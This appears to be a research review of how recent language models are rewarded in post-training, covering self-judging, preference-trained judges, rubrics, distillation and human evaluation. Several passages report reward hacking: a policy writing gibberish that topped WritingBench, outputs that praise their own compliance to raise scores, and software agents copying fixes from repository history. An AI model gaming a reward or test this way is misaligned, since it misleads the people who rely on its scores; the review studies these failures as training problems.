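The paper Writing-Zero shows how misleading an automatic score can be. Jia and colleagues trained a second model from the same starting point as the Writing-Zero model, using GRPO and a conventional reward model. Its output was largely gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, more than any other model they tested, while the Writing-Zero model scored 8.29. On the researchers' own test, the second model scored 2.83 and the Writing-Zero model scored 3.84.

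The human evaluation covered Writing-R1, a model trained by the same method from a more advanced starting point. People preferred Writing-R1 to its starting point in 47 cases, preferred the starting point in 13 and saw no difference in 106. Against a version trained with GRPO and the conventional reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 cases and lost 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In ArenaRL, Qwen3-Max was both the judge during training and one of the two evaluators. Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy is unlikely to have merely learned Qwen3-Max's preferences, because the evaluators usually agreed with people. But the evaluators disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases, and the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether those disagreements favored ArenaRL. Zhang and colleagues also report that the map service Amap's "core business metric" rose from 69% to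 80% for planning tasks, but they don't define the metric.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Supporters of self-scoring reply that a model may be able to recognize a good answer more easily than write one. A model that often omits the writer's nervousness from the first-date summary may still identify which of its four summaries includes it. Rewarding that summary would teach the model to mention the nervousness more often.

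A model doesn't have to be a very accurate judge for its scores to be useful in training. Suppose GRPO compares two answers and gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. If the judge picks the better answer with probability $a$, that answer's average advantage is $2a-1$. This is 0.15 for a judge that is right 57.5% of the time and 0.63 for one that is right 81.7% of the time. If the errors are random, even the weaker judge moves the policy toward better answers over many comparisons. But if the judge always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of answer, the policy learns that mistake, and more comparisons don't correct it.

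In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the pairwise judge agreed with the marked preferences on only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the conventional reward model, yet it produced the better policy. The conventional reward model was exploitable because it gave higher scores to texts that ended by explaining how well they met the request. The policy trained with it wrote explanations about seven times as long as those from Writing-Zero, the policy trained with the pairwise judge. But Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so the difference can't be attributed to the judge alone.

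A model that writes good answers may still be a poor judge of them. Before training, Lu and colleagues' model scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval, which tests answers, 3.2 points below the best version. On RewardBench, which tests judgment, it scored 57.22, but could reach 85.15 with training. The scoring instructions also matter. When Yuan and colleagues asked their early model to choose from five descriptions of quality instead of adding up points, its agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. They needed the human rankings to find out which instructions worked.

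None of these figures directly compares how well a model judges and writes answers to the same requests. A test could have a model write several answers and pick the one it rates highest, then ask people whether they prefer that answer to one picked at random. If they don't, training on the model's choices would do little to improve its answers.

### Whether checkable tasks keep the judge accurate

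Training on problems with known answers might also keep the judge accurate on open-ended ones. A model that learns to find mistakes in a proof or a program may become better at finding them in an essay. In URPO, the clearest test of this idea, adding checkable problems to the preference data raised the RewardBench score from 83.55 to 85.15, and adding them to a mixture of preferences and open-ended requests raised the AlpacaEval score from 43.11 to 44.84.

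Both gains are small, and both were in models that also trained on preference data. The model trained on checkable problems and its own scores, without preference data, reached only 62.39 on RewardBench. In this experiment, checkable problems improved a judge that had learned from preferences but could not replace the preference data.

Moonshot relies more heavily on this idea, since it updated K2's judge using checkable tasks throughout reinforcement learning. Moonshot says in its technical report that this improves K2's judgment on tasks without a checkable answer, but its description of the method includes no measurements of the judge before and after these updates. Such measurements would be most useful for tasks like writing fiction, where a program can check a story's length but not its quality.

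## How much human preference data do recent systems still use?

Some recent systems still learn from large collections of human preference labels, while others appear to need far fewer. Developers rarely publish exact numbers. NVIDIA trains judge models on human preferences and uses the judges' scores as the reward in GRPO. DeepSeek says its latest models need only a small set of human annotations because the models themselves use rubrics to judge answers to open-ended requests.

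### Five recent recipes

NVIDIA describes its Nemotron 3 models, from smallest to largest, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). DeepSeek describes two successors to R1 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table compares the sources of the five models' rewards.

| Model | Training method | Reward for checkable tasks | Reward for open-ended tasks | Human preference data stated | Not specified with the reward |
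|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | GRPO | Rules | A judge model, with a separate rubric for each prompt | None | Who wrote the rubrics; the judge's training data |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO for specialist models, then distillation | Rules and test cases | The model's own judgments, guided by rubrics | A "minimal set" of human annotations | The number and type of annotations |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | GRPO | Mostly programs, with a judge model for some tasks | A judge trained on human preferences | HelpSteer3 and part of a Chatbot Arena dataset | The number of training steps that used the judge |
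| *Nemotron 3 Super* | GRPO | Programs, tests and rubrics | A similar judge that also follows written principles | The same two sources and newly collected preferences | The size of the new collection |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Specialist models, some trained with GRPO, then distillation | Programs, tests and judge models | A larger judge trained on more data | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, without a count | What data NVIDIA added |

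The entry "None" for DeepSeek-V3.2 means only that DeepSeek mentions no preference labels when it describes the reward. The judge may still have been trained on such labels. The practices of two developers that release their models' weights are also weak evidence about companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may use a different mixture.

### GRPO with a judge trained on human preferences

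Nemotron 3 Nano is a counterexample to the claim that group-relative baselines eliminate the need for human preference labels, because NVIDIA used both GRPO and human preferences. It used GRPO first to train a judge model and then to train Nano on the judge's scores.

The judge started as Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model. It reads two responses to the same request, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also rates how they compare on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). *Nemotron 3 Nano* defines the reward for a judgment as

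$$R=-10F-|h_1-g_1|-|h_2-g_2|-|c-g_c|$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the judge's two helpfulness scores, $c$ is its comparison rating, and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_c$ are the corresponding values in the training data. $F$ is 1 if the judgment has the wrong format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two responses are labeled with scores of 4 and 2 and a comparison rating of 2. A judgment that matches all three numbers gets a reward of 0. One with scores of 4 and 3 and a rating of 3 gets −2, and one that ranks the wrong response higher, with scores of 2 and 4 and a rating of 5, gets −7. In a group of just these three judgments, the advantages would be about 1.02, 0.34 and −1.36, though NVIDIA used groups of eight. As with DeepSeek-GRM, GRPO needs the labels to identify the best judgments.

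Each step of Nano's own training then worked as follows:

1. Nano wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. The judge compared each response with the next one in the group, and the last with the first.
3. Each response received the average of its scores from two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second. If the judge scored two responses equally, its comparison rating broke the tie.
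4. A program adjusted the scores for length.
5. GRPO compared the adjusted scores within each group.

Arranging the responses in a circle takes 16 comparisons per prompt, instead of 120 for a round robin. That is still 2,048 comparisons per training step, and the judge makes all of them.

The adjustment for length was needed because Nano's reasoning grew quickly during this training, even though the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA gave the response with the shortest reasoning 0.5 points more than the one with the longest, and did the same for the length of the answers. The shortest responses could earn further bonuses only if their scores were near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Like R1's reward for keeping to one language, this adjustment needed no preference labels.

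### Are developers using fewer labels?

The published recipes don't show a general fall in the number of preference labels per model. NVIDIA's use appears to have grown. For Super, it trained the judge on HelpSteer3, parts of the Arena dataset it could use commercially, and what *Nemotron 3 Super* calls "some more recently collected human preference data". For Ultra, it increased the judge's training data again.

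NVIDIA says it made this last increase because larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially if the reward model is smaller or less capable. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built the new judge from Ultra itself and trained it on more data. If this pattern holds elsewhere, training better policies safely could require more preference data. But NVIDIA enlarged the judge and its dataset together, so the result doesn't show how much the additional data helped. It also doesn't show how much of that data people had labeled.

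Developers can also reuse labels. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another NVIDIA model, for which the company reused Nano's preference dataset and trained a judge from the same Qwen model. This judge compared every pair of responses to a prompt. Nano's labels were therefore used for at least two models, and the second may have needed no new ones, though it still depended on human preferences as much as Nano did.

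Stanford CRFM's transparency report on DeepSeek classifies ready-made preference data as an existing public dataset and counts only newly commissioned annotations as new human data. Under this scheme, a company could train entirely on HelpSteer3 and truthfully report that it had collected no human labels.

The public datasets also differ in who labeled them. The Arena dataset contains votes by Chatbot Arena's users, about 140,000 according to its name, and NVIDIA used only part of it. The third component of Nano's preference data, a set of safety examples, was synthetic, so Nano's dataset mixed human and machine-made data, as the Skywork collection did.

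Written principles can reduce the need for further labels once a judge has been trained. Ultra's judge can compare two responses using principles that a developer supplies with the request. After each round of training, NVIDIA tested the policy on its own chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then prepared data to correct them. Because the judge follows supplied principles, NVIDIA could change the judging criteria without retraining the judge.

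DeepSeek makes the clearest claim that labels have become less necessary. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it says it dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks because training them takes extensive human annotation. The same network now writes and judges the answers, as in Kimi K2, and reinforcement learning also improves its judging. DeepSeek says this works better and needs only a minimal set of diverse annotations.

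The claim is plausible, since a model that already reasons well may need fewer examples to learn what people want from a judge. But DeepSeek doesn't give the number of annotations, so "minimal" could mean hundreds of labels or tens of thousands. It also doesn't say whether the annotators compared responses, scored them or wrote rubrics, and it doesn't support the claim by comparing the new judge with the kind of reward model it replaced.

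DeepSeek's earlier disclosures are little help in estimating how much human preference data it used. For R1, Stanford CRFM also gave the company no points for disclosure of public datasets, web crawling or licensed data, so the gaps extend beyond human labels.

### Does a smaller share of training depend on preferences?

The share of training that depends on preference labels has probably fallen at DeepSeek, because the company has added many tasks that a program can check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 tasks for training agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines and code editors:

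| Type of agent | Tasks | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Written by models |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Taken from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Written by models |

These tasks alone outnumber the 66,000 general prompts listed for R1. But DeepSeek doesn't say how many general prompts it used for V3.2, so the share can't be calculated. Some of the search tasks also came from DeepSeek's earlier helpfulness training data, and a judge scored these against rubrics.

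NVIDIA's models show that developers can add checkable tasks without giving up preference rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports training on 21 environments and 37 datasets, ranging from mathematics to jailbreak resistance, and describes this as a large increase over Nano. NVIDIA used the preference-trained judge in a separate stage of reinforcement learning for Nano, but used it throughout the main stage for Super and again in a final human-feedback stage. Preference rewards thus affected more stages of Super's training than of Nano's, although NVIDIA doesn't say what proportion of the updates they accounted for.

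Even a small share of human feedback data can matter. When NVIDIA trained one of Ultra's specialist models to follow instructions and avoid false statements, it mixed in human feedback data to keep the model from overfitting to the other tasks and becoming less helpful. A program or a judge model could verify the answers to many of those tasks, but training on them didn't protect qualities that the checks didn't measure.

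#### Preferences passed on by distillation

The final stage of training can also hide a dependence on preference labels. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both finish with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model being trained, the *student*, learns from several specialist models, its *teachers*. The student writes a response, and a teacher for that type of task gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the advantage of a token is roughly

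$$\hat{A}_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69 and the student becomes more likely to use the token. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the advantage is −1.39. No reward model scores the response. NVIDIA used one response per prompt because its tests showed no benefit from more, so there was no group to average.

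Ultra's distillation used neither a group baseline nor a preference reward, but the student learned to imitate a chat teacher that had gone through several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. NVIDIA says it used human feedback for two of the eleven specialist teachers, the one for chat and the one for instruction following and factuality. This count doesn't show what share of Ultra's training depended on preferences, because the teachers may not have had equal weight and the student had its own earlier training.

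DeepSeek distilled V4 from more than ten specialist models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. Distillation could then transfer what the specialists had learned from rubrics and human annotations to the final model without further labels.

### Where the human work has moved

The recipes best support a third trend, in which people supply tests, reference answers, rubrics and explanations instead of simple preference labels. They don't show that the total amount of human work has stayed the same, because models now do some of this new work too.

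Like some of R1's programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's software tasks reused work that programmers had already done. DeepSeek searched GitHub for problem reports paired with the code changes that fixed them. Each pair needed a clear description, a correct fix and tests. A model then set up the software so the tests could run. DeepSeek accepted the result only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

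For its general agent tasks, DeepSeek had a model write the tests too. The model created a task, a solution and a Python function that verified the solution, then made the task gradually harder. In an example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and the second day's meal budget depends on the price of the hotel. A suitable plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check against these conditions, although the program can't check whether the traveler would enjoy the trip.

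Models wrote the prompts for about 64% of DeepSeek-V3.2's agent tasks. For the search tasks, they also wrote the questions and reference answers. Several models tried to answer each question, and another model checked the results. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer proved correct and all the other answers proved wrong.

Automatic tests have their own problems. A software agent can sometimes find the correct fix in the repository's history and copy it. To prevent this when training Ultra, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from each repository and blocked commands that could download them again. Tests can also be very narrow. In one of Nano's environments, with 9,000 tasks, a program checked only whether the output followed a required structure, so a well-formatted answer full of errors would have received the full reward.

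#### Rubrics and critiques based on human preferences

Systems that score outputs with rubrics can still depend on human preference labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that writes a rubric for each research question. The training data consists of human preferences between reports, and a good rubric should give the preferred report a higher score. For example, if people prefer a report that explains conflicting evidence to one that merely lists sources, the rubric should reward that explanation and not just the number of sources.

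The rubrics then provide the reward for training agents that write reports, so the preference labels still influence it through the choice of criteria.

*EnGRICH* (2026) uses more information from people by adding human critiques, which explain what is good or bad about a response, to the training of judge models. The critiques address a weakness of preference labels, which give a judge full credit for choosing the right response even when its reason is bad.

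A simplified example shows what a critique can add. Suppose a person compares two answers about a medicine and prefers the first because the second gives a dangerous dose. A judge model makes four attempts. In the first, it chooses correctly and notices the dose. In the second and third, it chooses correctly but only because the answer is longer. In the fourth, it chooses wrongly. If the reward depends only on the choice, the three correct attempts each get an advantage of 0.58. If half the reward depends on agreement with the person's reason, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the only correct attempt that is reinforced is the one in which the judge noticed the dose.

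The method used a limited number of human critiques to improve judges built from two models on all seven benchmarks in the study. The judges' own critiques also improved in further tests. This is evidence that human input still makes judges better in late 2026, but it doesn't establish how much a policy trained by such a judge would improve. The number of labels is also a poor measure of human effort, because writing an explanation takes much longer than marking a preference. A developer could collect fewer labels and still pay for more hours of work.

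People also still write example responses. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining rewards from rules, reward models that score outcomes, and judge models. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can specify exactly, while judge models are harder to exploit but score less consistently. Z.ai also added high-quality responses written by people to improve the model's style. DeepSeek had used human rewriting for a similar purpose in R1.

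### Human comparisons in evaluation

Developers still ask people to compare finished models, even when they claim to need few human annotations during training. DeepSeek tested V4 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese from 13 industries, such as finance, education and law. Annotators compared its results with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which model had produced which. They judged task completion, instruction following, content quality and formatting. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that automatic measures usually miss important aspects of quality in such open-ended work.

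V4 won or tied 63% of its comparisons with Opus, but that figure alone doesn't support DeepSeek's conclusion that V4 outperformed Opus. Opus won the other 37%, so V4 lost more often than it won if more than 26% of the comparisons were ties. There were also only 30 tasks, so a few different verdicts could change the result considerably.

DeepSeek used its own staff for other evaluations. More than 50 engineers contributed about 200 programming tasks from their work, with human-written scoring rubrics, and DeepSeek kept 30 of the tasks as a test. V4 passed 67%, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers, 52% said V4 was ready to be their main programming model and another 39% leaned towards yes. Their opinions are informative because they had used the model in their daily work, but they were also judging their employer's product.

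DeepSeek used votes from Chatbot Arena to check whether a more efficient way of processing long texts had made V3.2 worse. It compared an experimental version of V3.2 with its predecessor, which had received the same training after pretraining, and the two models' ratings in November 2025 were close. DeepSeek preferred the Arena to its own direct tests of human preference, which it considered prone to bias.

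NVIDIA trained Nano with a judge that had learned from human preferences, but its published test of Nano's chat ability used GPT-4.1 as the judge. On that test, a benchmark of difficult chat requests called Arena-Hard-V2, Nano scored 67.7, compared with 57.8 for a Qwen3 model of similar size. Liang and colleagues' results showed that such a score can differ sharply from people's ratings.
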